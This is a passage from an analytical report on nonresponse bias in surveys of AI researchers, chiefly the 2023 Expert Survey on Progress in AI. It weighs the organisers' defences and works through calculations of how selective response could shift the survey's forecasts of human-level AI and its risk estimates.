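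The vague wording protects the forecasts of dates much less, because "the future of AI progress" fairly describes a question about when HLMI will arrive. Someone who expects dramatic progress soon will probably find the phrase more inviting than someone who expects little to change. The organisers could measure the effect by sending a random half of the list an email that names human-level AI and extinction, then comparing the two sets of answers. Neither the paper nor the FAQ on the survey's methods describes such a test.

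Many people ignore the survey invitation for reasons unrelated to AI. Margaret Mitchell, who was invited, told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would therefore attract people with less email to answer, who tend to be junior, and people "keen to have their voices heard". The second group is the relevant one here, but one person's guess can't establish how large it is.

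### The sender and the links

The emails listed some of the organisers' names and three affiliations: the University of Oxford, the University of Bonn and AI Impacts. A recipient who recognised AI Impacts could guess that the survey would ask about risk. Grace and colleagues accept that such guesses were becoming more likely, because earlier rounds had received a lot of public attention and many researchers had already taken part in one.

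Scientific American reported a related complaint in January 2024. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and journalist who has studied the movement, said this focus makes some people in AI uncomfortable. In the FAQ, Katja Grace answers the charge that the organisers might slant the survey to please funders. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce it elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of the organisers' conduct, but it doesn't address recipients who delete the email because they dislike effective altruism.

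Grace argues that few people recognise the senders, or that recognition makes little difference. The 2022 logo trials found no clear effect, though they were too noisy to rule out a moderate one. In the 2024 round, four people mentioned her by name in their written comments, and two of them said they knew of her. These comments are weak evidence about recognition among non-respondents, who left none. She also notes that the median chance respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

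Her best argument compares respondents by where they took their first degree. Those who studied in the United States are more likely to know AI Impacts than those who studied in Asia, so if recognition brought in worried people, the North American figures should be higher. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among North American graduates and 10% among Asian ones. Regional differences in opinion could hide a small effect of recognition, but a large one seems unlikely.

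According to the AI Impacts FAQ, the 2023 invitation also linked to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which does not mention extinction, and to a web page about the 2022 survey that takes a while to reach the subject. Grace concludes that few people could have learned about the risk questions this way, which seems right. But she also notes that the 2016 abstract is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, so anyone who followed that link learned that the survey was about timelines.

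Some recipients would have remembered an earlier invitation. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people in 2022, who would have made up about a fifth of the 2023 list even if all of them had been on it. The 2024 round used the same six venues as 2023, so more of its recipients had probably seen the survey before. A vague email would have hidden less from them.

### The first three pages

According to the AI Impacts FAQ, people who opened the 2023 survey could see three pages of questions before they had to answer any. Only the third page mentioned human extinction. That page appears to have contained the survey's only mandatory question, which told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked how good or bad it would be for humanity in the long run.

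Of the people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) answered nothing. Grace argues that any bias from them is small, and that many probably left before the third page. She does not report how many left at each page, which would show whether many left that early.

If all 492 had left because they thought the risk was negligible, adding them to the sample would cut the share of people who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. If all 492 had thought HLMI had no chance of arriving by 2047, adding them would lower the aggregate forecast for that year from 50% to about 42% and move the 50% date roughly four years later. Both cases are extreme, since many of the 492 must have left because they were busy or bored. People leaving at this stage could therefore change the results noticeably but not drastically.

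Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined to answer because of them. He thought many took the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom, and he objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be built, which not every AI researcher accepts.

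The forecasting question is fairer to researchers who doubt that HLMI is possible than the question about long-run effects, because they can answer "never" and have that answer counted. But a researcher who quits the survey in protest at one question is missing from the results of the other as well. If these doubters quit more often than other researchers, the sample will contain too few "never" answers.

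### After the first answer

In 2023, 95% of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. Grace uses this figure to make two separate arguments in the FAQ.

One argument is that drop-out could hardly have changed the risk figures. She takes the worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least concerned people in the sample and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the final extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th and 45th percentiles, and both are still 5%. This is convincing because so many respondents typed exactly 5% that small changes in the sample don't move the median.

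The other argument is that if many researchers had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many of those who started it should have quit when they reached those questions. Few did, so by this argument few people can have stayed away for that reason. This argument is weaker, because quitting a survey and not starting it are different decisions. Respondents reached the last extinction question at the end, when they had already spent most of the 16 minutes and would presumably receive $50 for finishing, whereas deleting an email takes almost no effort.

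People who dislike the questions may still finish the survey. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he took part and later regretted it, because the survey dwelt on "baseless speculation about human extinction". He is presumably among the 95% who finished. His case shows that the sample includes some critics, which helps the survey, but also that a high completion rate does not mean that respondents approved of it.

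Grace also rejects the idea that extinction questions dominated the survey from the start. About half of the respondents first answered a question on eleven possible worries, such as misinformation and inequality, though the list also included a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe.

The 2022 results are much more vulnerable to bias from drop-out than the 2023 results. In 2022, 202 of the 738 respondents (27%) left partway through, and only 559 (76%) answered the question on the long-run effects of HLMI, compared with 97% in 2023. If everyone who left was less concerned than the median person, the true 2022 median would be at about the 31st percentile of those who stayed, which could easily be below 5%. AI Impacts changed the order and flow of the questions between the two rounds, which may explain some of the rise in completion. Grace's defence on drop-out uses only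 the 2023 figures, so it does not cover 2022.

### Reasons people gave for declining

Twelve people used the 2024 link for explaining a refusal. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing down AI and attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". These reasons suggest that both would have given low figures for extinction risk, but their views on when HLMI will arrive are harder to guess.

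Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that, based on this tiny poll, opinion could account for about 10% of non-respondents. She thinks the real share is lower and that even 10% would have a small effect. But two out of twelve is 17%, and with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to nearly half.

Grace's conclusion about the effect holds at her figure of 10%. If a tenth of the 2023 non-respondents would all have put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, and the other non-respondents were like the respondents, then 53% of everyone invited would have given at least 5%, and the median would not change. At 17%, the raw result of her poll, the share would be just under half, so the median would fall below 5%.

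The other ten can't simply be counted as neutral. Grace notes that someone who says they have no time might have found 15 minutes for a subject that worried them more.

Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey also drew an opinion-based refusal. They published a reply from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, who had been a keynote speaker at one of the conferences they surveyed. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and called any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. He would very likely not have given an early date for HLMI.

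Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 other non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to answer. Three did. The one from the conference gave dates earlier than that group's mean but later than its median, and the two cited authors gave dates earlier than both their group's mean and its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, though they admit that three people are too few for a confident judgement. Someone with Dreyfus's attitude would also have refused the second request, and the three who answered had probably just been busy.

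### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Grace (2024) announced the 2023 results on the forum on 6 January, in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. In the first comment, a user called "lilly" argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about risk, and that these people may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Grace replied that the email had not been that specific about the topic. The commenter agreed that vagueness was the right choice but thought a 15% response rate still left too much room for bias, for example because respondents were probably more familiar than others with the earlier AI Impacts surveys.

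Grace also asked where the critic's picture of unconcerned researchers came from, and why it should be less biased than the survey. The critic cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom felt that the results did not match what friends and colleagues said. This is weak evidence, because friends and colleagues are also a sample, and nobody knows how they were selected. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that his impressions of academic opinion broadly matched the survey.

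Christiano pushed the critic to say how large the bias might be. He thought it implausible that worried researchers were two or three times as likely to answer as unworried ones, because the email was only about progress in AI. He expected a ratio of no more than about 1.5, the size of the largest gaps in response between groups such as academics and industry staff. He also cited the "piranha problem", the statistical point that a single outcome can't have many large and independent causes. If views on AI risk doubled the chance of answering a vague email, many other traits should have equally large effects, and they can't all have them.

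These are sensible reasons to doubt a very large effect on the risk questions, but they don't show that it is at most 1.5. The piranha argument implies that there can't be many strong influences, but opinion could still be one of them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, response rates also differed twofold between the AGI attendees and the most cited authors, who had quite different views, although knowing the organisers was the likelier cause.

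Christiano also considered whether people who had read news coverage of earlier rounds might answer more often if they were worried. He thought even the direction of this effect was unclear. A sceptic annoyed by the headlines could reply to correct them, or ignore the survey to avoid lending it support.

Another commenter, Joshua Blake, thought the survey was about as good as one could expect but still likely to have some bias. He wished the organisers had asked respondents how much work they had done on AI safety. The answers would have shown directly how many safety researchers were in the sample, which Grace has since had to estimate.

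### How much respondents had thought about the subject

The estimate relies on two questions about past interest. Of the 2023 respondents, 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would be developed, and 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace and colleagues write in the body of the paper that this "would seem to count against" the idea that much of the sample had an ideological stake in AI's future. In an appendix, they write that it seems to rule the idea out.

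The milder version is right. These percentages describe only the people who answered, so they can't show whether interested people answered more often. If researchers with a great deal of interest were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they could be only 3.7% of those invited and still make up 10.3% of respondents.

The most interested people could have skewed the results only to a limited extent. If everyone in the 7.6% was certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, removing them would lower the aggregate forecast for that year from 50% to 46% and make the 50% date about two years later. Among all respondents, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if everyone in the 10.3% did so, the share among the rest would still be 31%.

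The weak point is the cut-off, which leaves out people who answered "a lot". The questionnaire explained "a great deal" with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine", while "a lot", the next answer down, meant having thought enough to hold one's own views. People with settled views may well be drawn to a survey that asks for them. A table in the paper puts 1,113 people, about 41% of respondents, in the top two categories for social impacts. The table contains a mistake, because it also shows 71% of those people giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while another table gives the same group a median of 5%. The size of the group is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly larger than 10.3%.

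Other answers suggest that people campaigning about AI risk did not make up a large share of the sample. When the organisers asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Few people who took the survey to raise the alarm would say that, although some respondents may have been thinking of the general public's concerns.

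### The low-interest test

Grace's strongest argument in the AI Impacts FAQ rests on the respondents who had thought least about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They answered "very little" (for example, they can't remember thinking about it) or "a little" (it has come up in conversation a few times). Their median probability for human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Grace reasons that someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. These people are also unlikely to have known the organisers or guessed what the survey would ask.

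The median stays at 5% without the worried enthusiasts, so they did not produce it. But the test does not rule out that people's opinions affected whether they responded.

Excluding the respondents most interested in AI's social impacts can't rule out this bias, because the remaining respondents also chose to take the survey. A researcher can dismiss the subject without having thought about it much, and mild irritation may be enough to make them delete the invitation. Suppose that 1,000 researchers have barely considered AI's social impacts, and that 400 of them would put the risk at 5% or more and 600 would put it below 5%. If 16% of the 400 reply and 8% of the 600 do, the organisers receive 64 answers of 5% or more and 48 below 5%. The median answer from this low-interest group would be at least 5%, although most of the 1,000 would have given a lower figure.

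Second, the median could miss a real difference between groups because so many people gave the same round number. Grace calculated that the answers at the 45th and 50th percentiles were both 5%. The median was higher, at 9%, among those who had thought a lot about the question. The mean and the share giving at least 10% would be more sensitive, but the FAQ reports only the median for the low-interest group.

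### The missing test on timelines

Neither the paper nor the FAQ applies the test to the HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues break those forecasts down by region, years in the field, citations and publication venue, but not by how much respondents had thought about the question. The omission is strange because the survey included the question needed for this comparison, and because interest in when HLMI will arrive seems more likely than worry about extinction to make someone open an email about the future of AI progress.

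The closest the paper comes to testing this is a question that asked 671 people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. 10% said "a lot", 46% "a moderate amount" and 44% "not much". If people who expected HLMI unusually early had been overrepresented in the sample, one might expect more respondents to say "a lot". But people often assume that their colleagues agree with them, so this is only slight evidence that they weren't.

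Anyone could run the missing test, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers. An analyst would average the probability curves of people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would be developed, then compare their 50% date with the date for everyone else. If a quarter of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question were in that group, the analyst could detect a gap of about three years or more.

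Even a modest gap between the dates given by interested and uninterested respondents would matter. If uninterested respondents expected HLMI in 2055 and the others in 2045, the published date would probably be too early, because uninterested people are presumably more common among those who never replied. If the two dates were the same, interest in the subject could largely be ruled out as a source of bias in the timelines. The survey would still miss people who object to it, such as Dreyfus and Dietterich.

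## Comparing those who answered with those who did not

Survey organisers don't have non-respondents' opinions, but most researchers have a web page, so organisers can compare public facts about respondents with the same facts about a random sample of non-respondents. They can then check whether respondents with different backgrounds give different forecasts. A trait biases the average only if both differences exist, because the bias is roughly the difference in how common the trait is multiplied by the difference in opinion between people with and without it. For example, if women reply less often than men but forecast the same date for human-level AI, their lower response rate does not bias the average forecast.

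The teams behind the 2016, 2019 and 2023 surveys all did this.

### 2016 and 2019

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar to collect data on 406 respondents and 399 randomly chosen authors who had not replied. The data covered gender, region of first degree, citations and years since starting a PhD. However, the same paper reports only 352 replies. The extra respondents may have started the questionnaire without getting far, since Zhang and colleagues later counted 472 researchers who had completed some part of it.

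For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues compared all 524 respondents with 446 randomly chosen non-respondents, and added workplace and current PhD enrolment to the characteristics compared.

| | Respondents, 2016 | Non-respondents, 2016 | Respondents, 2019 | Non-respondents, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People looked up | 406 | 399 | 524 | 446 |
| Men | 92% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% | 39% | 43% |
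| First degree in North America | 25% | 22% | 27% | 25% |
| Typical number of citations | about 370 | about 600 | about 520 | about 850 |
| Years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 | | |
| Currently enrolled in a PhD | | | 33% | 20% |
| Works in academia | | | 80% | 68% |
| Works in industry | | | 35% | 36% |

The citation figures are geometric means, calculated from the average logarithms reported in the two papers, because a few very highly cited researchers would distort a plain average.

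In the 2016 survey, respondents had started their PhDs two and a half years more recently than non-respondents, a gap that would arise by chance less than one time in 10,000. Women made up 5% of respondents and 10% of non-respondents. Chance could easily explain the regional differences. Grace and colleagues called the differences between the two groups small, which is fair for region but understates the gap in seniority.

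When two groups are compared on many traits, about one comparison in twenty will look significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this with Holm's method, which tests the smallest p-value against 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest against 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Four differences remained significant. Respondents were more likely to be PhD students and to work in academia, and they had fewer citations and a lower h-index (a measure that combines how much a researcher publishes with how often others cite it). A 1.3-year gap in average graduation date was not significant after the correction, though it would have been if tested alone.

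These traits overlap, because students have few citations and work at universities. When Zhang and colleagues included them all in one regression, only the h-index and working in academia still predicted who had replied. Judging by the regression's F-statistic, all the traits together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in who answered.

The team concluded that there was no worrying level of response bias. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a companion paper about researchers' migration plans, describes the skew towards academics as common in surveys of AI talent. In 2019, respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to have a university post, with or without a company job alongside it, but industry's share was almost the same in both groups. The percentages for academia and industry add up to more than 100 because some people work in both.

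The 2019 comparison also doesn't settle the question for forecasts, because it covers all 524 respondents and only 296 gave forecasts that the team could use. A technical error had left some questions out of part of the sample's questionnaires, and the team sent a corrected version in March 2020, five months after the survey closed. Most of the other 228 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions. The published table can't show whether these 228 differed from the 296 who gave usable forecasts.

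Even the response rate for that survey is uncertain. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report the same 524 replies but divide them by 3,030 people, including those who had taken part in 2016. That gives 17%, while the forecasting paper reports 20%.

### Two kinds of ratio in 2023

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and compared the two groups by gender, region, PhD start year, citations, and whether they worked in industry or academia. They describe the data as their best guesses from public sources. They published the results as two different kinds of ratio, without the underlying counts.

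People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

To put them on one scale, let k be the ratio of the first kind and r the overall response rate. The group's response rate as a share of the average is then

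k / (r × k + 1 − r)

With k = 0.61 and r = 0.15, this comes to 0.61 / 0.94, or about 65%. This is higher than 61% because the average includes the respondents, among whom the group is less common.

| Group | Published ratio | Compared with | Share of the average response rate | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in industry | 61% | non-respondents | 65% | 9.7% |
| Women | 66% | non-respondents | 70% | 10.4% |
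| 1,000 or more citations | 69% | average | 69% | 10.4% |
| In Asia | 84% | average | 84% | 12.6% |

AI Impacts words two of these differently in its FAQ. It gives 66% as women's rate relative to the average, which would make the conversion unnecessary, and says the Asian figure refers to people who did their undergraduate study in Asia. The first discrepancy matters little because the figure for women is imprecise. If about a tenth of the non-respondents were women, the samples included roughly 59 female non-respondents and 24 female respondents, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.4 to just over 1. The gap is probably real, though, because women were also less common among respondents in 2016 and, slightly, in 2019.

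The second discrepancy matters more, because "people in Asia" and "people who studied in Asia" may be very different groups. In the 2019 survey, 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia but only 12% worked there. If the FAQ is right, comparing people who studied in Asia with the average also understates the gap, because such a large group pulls the average down towards its own rate. Of the 1,609 people whose HLMI forecasts Grace and colleagues break down by region, 624 (39%) had studied in Asia. For a group with 84% of the average response rate to make up that share of replies, it must have been about 46% of those invited. Everyone else must then have responded at about 114% of the average, or 17%. Researchers who had studied in Asia would therefore have been only about three quarters as likely to reply as the rest.

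According to the abstract of the 2023 paper, "most groups responded at similar rates", which overstates the similarity. The team compared five traits and reports a gap for four, and for three of those the gap is about a third. The word "most" can be defended by also counting the complementary groups, such as men, people outside Asia and people with fewer citations. But men make up about nine tenths of the list, so their rate has to be close to the average whatever the rate among women. If women responded at 70% of the average rate, men responded at 103%.

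### Traits that went with earlier or later forecasts

In all three surveys, where respondents took their first degree was the only background trait clearly linked to when they expected HLMI, though that link was uncertain in 2019.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the logarithm of each respondent's median number of years until HLMI. With other traits held fixed, the median was 2.9 times as long for respondents who had studied in North America as for those who had studied in Asia, and 1.7 times as long for those who had studied in Europe. Gender, citations and seniority had no significant effect, but the finding is weak for gender because so few women replied. Women expected HLMI an estimated 22% sooner than men, with a 95% interval from 64% sooner to 68% later.

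In 2019, respondents who had studied in Asia again expected HLMI sooner than those who had studied in North America. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 49%, although the coefficient in their table, −0.472 on a logarithmic scale, works out at 38%. They ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after Holm's correction. Citations, type of workplace and gender again did not predict forecasts. Familiarity with AI safety did not predict them either, although critics suspect that people who follow the subject are more likely to answer. With 289 forecasts, the test could have missed a modest effect, and the non-significant estimate was that people familiar with AI safety expected HLMI later.

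In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those from all other regions combined. Grace and colleagues found that most other traits had no significant association with the date respondents expected or with their views on how HLMI would turn out, but women gave lower probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The paper also breaks down one risk answer by seniority. Overall, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with 10,000 or more citations. The share fell with time spent in the current field, to 54% of those with at least five years, 51% with at least ten and 48% with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues say that seniority had little effect, but this is truer of citations than of experience. If the most experienced researchers were as unlikely to reply as the highly cited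 ones, the survey slightly overstates concern about risk.

In 2023 both checks showed a difference by place of study. People who had studied in Asia replied less often and expected HLMI sooner. They were also slightly underrepresented among respondents in 2016 and 2019. Chance could explain either of those gaps, but the direction was the same in all three surveys. As AI Impacts points out in the FAQ, weighting these researchers properly would make the published date slightly earlier. Critics who say that enthusiasts for early AI fill the sample fear a bias in the opposite direction.

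The reason for the regional gap is unclear. First degrees are a stand-in for nationality, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that they indicate the wrong nationality for up to 20% of people. Many of the researchers concerned had long since moved elsewhere.

### What a match on background leaves open

Grace and colleagues wrote that they could rule out large bias in the 2016 survey from the traits they had measured, but not bias from traits they had not measured. This is a careful statement of what this kind of test can show, but reports of a "representative" sample tend to omit the caveat about unmeasured traits.

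The traits that differed most between respondents and non-respondents, such as citations and seniority, barely predicted the forecasts, so nonresponse among professors did little to distort the forecast date. For the same reason, even a perfect match on citations would have been poor evidence that the sample's opinions were typical.

Even region explains little about any one person's forecast. Suppose half the field studied in Asia and on average expects HLMI 11 years sooner than the other half, while individual forecasts typically differ from their half's average by 40 years. Region would then account for about 2% of the variation in forecasts. The other 98% could be linked to the decision to reply, and comparing the regions of those who replied and those who did not would not detect it.

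Missing data weaken the comparison a little further. In 2016 the team could not find the region of study for 8% of respondents and 12.5% of non-respondents, so this information was missing more often for the group the team most needed to know about.

The organisers could compare respondents and nonrespondents by their publicly expressed views as well as their background. Two open letters on the dangers of AI drew many signatures in 2023, before that year's survey. Matching the signatories' names against the 18,459 people with working addresses would be inexpensive and would show whether signatories replied more often than others. This would directly test whether the most worried researchers were keener to take part, but it would provide no information about people who think the danger is nonsense and little about forecast dates.

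### Non-respondents with forecasts on file

The 2019 survey allows a better test, though Zhang and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. They wrote again to the 352 people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. The other 268 did not, but their 2016 forecasts were already on file and can be compared with those of the 84.

Those who replied and those who did not had similar average citation counts (2,687 and 2,729) and had started their PhDs at about the same time. The groups differed again by region, as 14% of those who replied had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not.

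Opinions can be compared too, because the team could link 49 respondents to their 2016 answers. Those 49 had given HLMI a 50% chance by 2062, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample analysed in the same way. They had given it a 22% chance by 2045, compared with 30% for the whole sample. The people willing to answer a second time had therefore expected HLMI slightly later than the sample as a whole. If enthusiasm for early AI made people keen to answer surveys, they should have expected it sooner.

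This is weak evidence because it comes from only 49 people. When they moved their own date by 14 years between the two surveys, the team could not distinguish the shift from chance, so a gap of four years means little. The shortage of people who had studied in Asia may also explain the gap. Everyone had agreed to take at least one survey about AI, so the comparison does not cover people who always refuse.

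AI Impacts could repeat this on a much larger scale. The 2024 round must have gone to many of the 2,778 people who had answered the year before. AI Impacts could compare the 2023 forecasts of those who replied again with those of people who did not, without any new fieldwork. The organisers would need a link between each person's answers and their address, which they may not have kept, since they promised to anonymise the results.

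### Pressing people to answer

The most direct approach is to choose a random sample of non-respondents and work hard to get answers from them. Their replies then stand in for all the non-respondents. Suppose that 15% of those invited answer at first and give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 on average. The organisers pick 300 of the others at random and telephone them, and 180 agree to answer, with an average of 45%. The estimate for everyone is

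0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 45% = 46%

The 180 reluctant people get far more weight in the estimate than the thousands who replied at once, because they represent 85% of the list. This makes the estimate noisier, with a margin of roughly 4 points either way if individual answers have a standard deviation of 35 points. But the share of the list whose views remain unknown falls from 85% to 34%, because only 40% of those who did not reply at first also refused the telephone call.

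Müller and Bostrom did a small version of this when they personally emailed 28 non-respondents and got three answers. Those three were still volunteers, so weighting them up to represent the other non-respondents would be a mistake. A follow-up needs a stronger inducement than a personal email to reach more of the people who didn't answer.

### Early and late replies

A simpler test uses only the replies the organisers already have. People who answer the first email are presumably more interested in the survey than those who answer after the fourth reminder, and those who never answer may resemble the late group more than the early one. If the average forecast rises or falls with each reminder, that suggests whether non-respondents would have given higher or lower forecasts. Suppose that people who replied to the 2023 invitation had on average given HLMI a 52% chance of arriving by 2047,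 those who replied after the second reminder 50%, and those who replied after the last one 47%. This would suggest that non-respondents would have given an average below 47%.

The 2023 survey is large enough to compare people who answered after few reminders with those who answered after many. If the organisers split the 1,714 HLMI forecasts into three equal groups by the number of reminders each person had received, a gap of about 4 points between the first and last groups would be distinguishable from chance. Grace and colleagues report no such comparison, nor do Zhang and colleagues in their account of the 2019 survey. Anyone could make it if the published data include the time of each answer.

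Similar answers from early and late respondents would be only mildly reassuring. Most people had nine days to answer, so someone who replied on the eighth day may have been travelling on the first. Late replies are a fair guide to how people who were too busy would have answered, but a poor guide to the views of people who dislike the survey, because reminders would not persuade them to respond.

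### Paying some people more

Payment can persuade some people who ignore reminders to respond, and AI Impacts has suggested testing for bias by paying some respondents far more than $50. If the organisers offered three or more amounts to randomly chosen groups, they could plot each group's average forecast against its response rate. A flat line would suggest that willingness to answer has little to do with opinion. A sloping line would give a rough estimate of the average forecast if everyone responded, although extending it from a 30% response rate to 100% assumes that it stays straight far beyond the data.

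The 2019 team offered everyone the same one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card, so its data can't be used in this way.

The 2023 pilot comes closest to such a comparison. Grace and colleagues randomly offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another, but they do not report whether the two groups' answers differed. Only replies that arrived before the unpaid group also got the offer would count, and there can't have been many. If 10% of the paid group and 6% of the unpaid group had replied by then, about 62 and 37 of them would have given HLMI forecasts, since roughly three in five respondents were asked for one. With so few forecasts, only a gap of about 14 percentage points in the average probability for 2047 would be detectable. A pilot five times as large, with the unpaid group left unpaid until the survey closed, could have detected a gap of about 6 points.

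## How much bias would change the results

In its FAQ on methods, AI Impacts calls it implausible that any remaining nonresponse bias substantially affects the ESPAI's results. Whether it does depends on how strongly people's opinions influenced their decision to reply, which nobody has measured. But the published figures can be used to calculate how strong that influence would have to be to change each result. Except where a source is named, the calculations below are this report's own and apply the formulas for nonresponse bias to the 2023 figures.

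### Weighting by region

Region is the only measured trait associated with both response rate and forecast dates. People who had studied in Asia made up 38.8% of the respondents in Grace and colleagues' regional breakdown of HLMI forecasts. If they replied at 84% of the average rate, they made up 46.2% of those invited. To correct for this, an analyst would give each of their answers a weight of 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 and each answer from everyone else a weight of 53.8 / 61.2 = 0.88.

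They expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, so weighting would make the date earlier by about

(46.2% − 38.8%) × 11 years = 0.8 years

The 50% date would move from 2047 to 2046. This is approximate because the published date comes from averaging probability curves, not years.

The calculation assumes that researchers who work in Asia are the same people who studied there. If the low response rate applies only to those working in Asia, who were 12% of respondents in 2019, weighting would raise their share to 14.3% and move the date by about three months.

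Weighting by citations would barely change the risk results. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Of those who replied, 59.0% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. If these researchers made up 30% of the sample, weighting would raise their share to 43% and the overall figure from 57.8% to 58.0%.

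Joshua Blake, commenting on Grace's announcement of the results, wanted to see weighting tried but guessed from the paper's appendix that it would have only small effects. His guess seems right for the traits the team measured.

### When the reason for not replying is unmeasured

An analyst can weight by many traits at once by estimating each person's response propensity, or chance of replying. The usual method is to fit a model that predicts who replied from the recorded traits of a sample of respondents and non-respondents. Each respondent then counts 1/p times, where p is their predicted response propensity. If the model gave 12.6% for people who had studied in Asia and 17.1% for everyone else, each reply from the first group would stand for 7.9 invited people and each reply from the second for 5.8. This weighting removes the bias if people with the same recorded traits are equally likely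 to reply whatever their opinions.

Weighting fails if opinions affect response among people with the same traits. Suppose that in every region, researchers who expect HLMI early are 1.5 times as likely to reply as those who expect it late. Weighting by region would then leave the surplus of early forecasts in place and could make the estimate worse. The shortage of people who studied in Asia makes the published date slightly too late, while the surplus of early forecasters makes it too early, so the two errors partly cancel. Correcting only the regional error would move the date from 2047 to 2046, further from the truth.

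Weighting can miss a difference in opinion. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) compared people who said they would probably join a survey panel combining humans and AI with people who said they probably wouldn't. Those likely to join had a more positive attitude to AI, scoring 3.63 on average against 3.13. They also leaned further to the right politically and included more men, but the two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not have changed the gap in attitudes. These are stated intentions about a panel that itself uses AI, so they are a poor guide to how AI researchers respond to an emailed survey invitation.

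The ESPAI did ask respondents how much they had thought about HLMI and its social impacts, which is closer to opinion. But an analyst can't weight the sample by their answers without knowing how common each answer is among everyone invited, and nobody has collected answers from the 15,681 people who did not reply.

### If people who expect HLMI early replied more often

Suppose that half of the respondents gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2047 and the other half gave it 25%, which matches the published average of 50%. If the early half was 1.5 times as likely to reply, its true share of the field is

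(0.5 / 1.5) / (0.5 / 1.5 + 0.5) = 40%

The true average is then 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 25% = 45%. If the early half was twice as likely to reply, it makes up a third of the field, and the true average is about 42%.

The aggregate forecast rises by an average of 2 points a year between 2027 and 2047. At that rate, the 50% date would move about 2.5 years later if the half of researchers with earlier forecasts were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the other half, and about 4 years later if they were twice as likely. The curve probably rises more slowly around 2047 than at the start. At 1.5 points a year, the date would move 3 to 6 years later, to between 2050 and 2053.

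The effect would be larger if opinions were further apart. In the most extreme case, half of the respondents would have been certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047 and the other half certain that it would not. The true average would then be 40% if the first group had been 1.5 times as likely to reply as the second, and 33% if it had been twice as likely. No set of forecasts averaging 50% could produce a larger error with the same difference in response rates. So if no researcher was more than 1.5 times as likely to reply as any other, the true figure for 2047 is between 40% and 60%, and the 50% date is roughly between 2042 and 2054.

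Müller and Bostrom worried about nonresponse from a narrower group, people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea. If a tenth of the field believes that HLMI will never arrive and none of them replied, the true average for 2047 is 0.9 × 50% = 45%, the same five-point error as when the early half was 1.5 times as likely to reply. If that tenth replied half as often as everyone else, the true average is 47.5%.

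The choice of average also affects how much selection matters. In his reanalysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski combined the individual curves using the median instead of the mean, mainly because the median gives the same result whether it is taken over probabilities or years. Suppose that respondents' forecasts for 2047 were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and that people above 50% were 1.5 times as likely to reply. The mean and median of the replies would both be 50%, but the true mean would be 45% and the true median 42%. The median is therefore more sensitive to this kind of selection, at least when opinions are spread this widely.

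An analyst could replace these invented spreads of opinion with the real ones. AI Impacts' December 2024 post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, introduced Adamczewski's report and open-source code for analysing the data. Giving less weight to respondents with early forecasts and recalculating the date for several response ratios should be a small job.

### The 5% median for extremely bad outcomes

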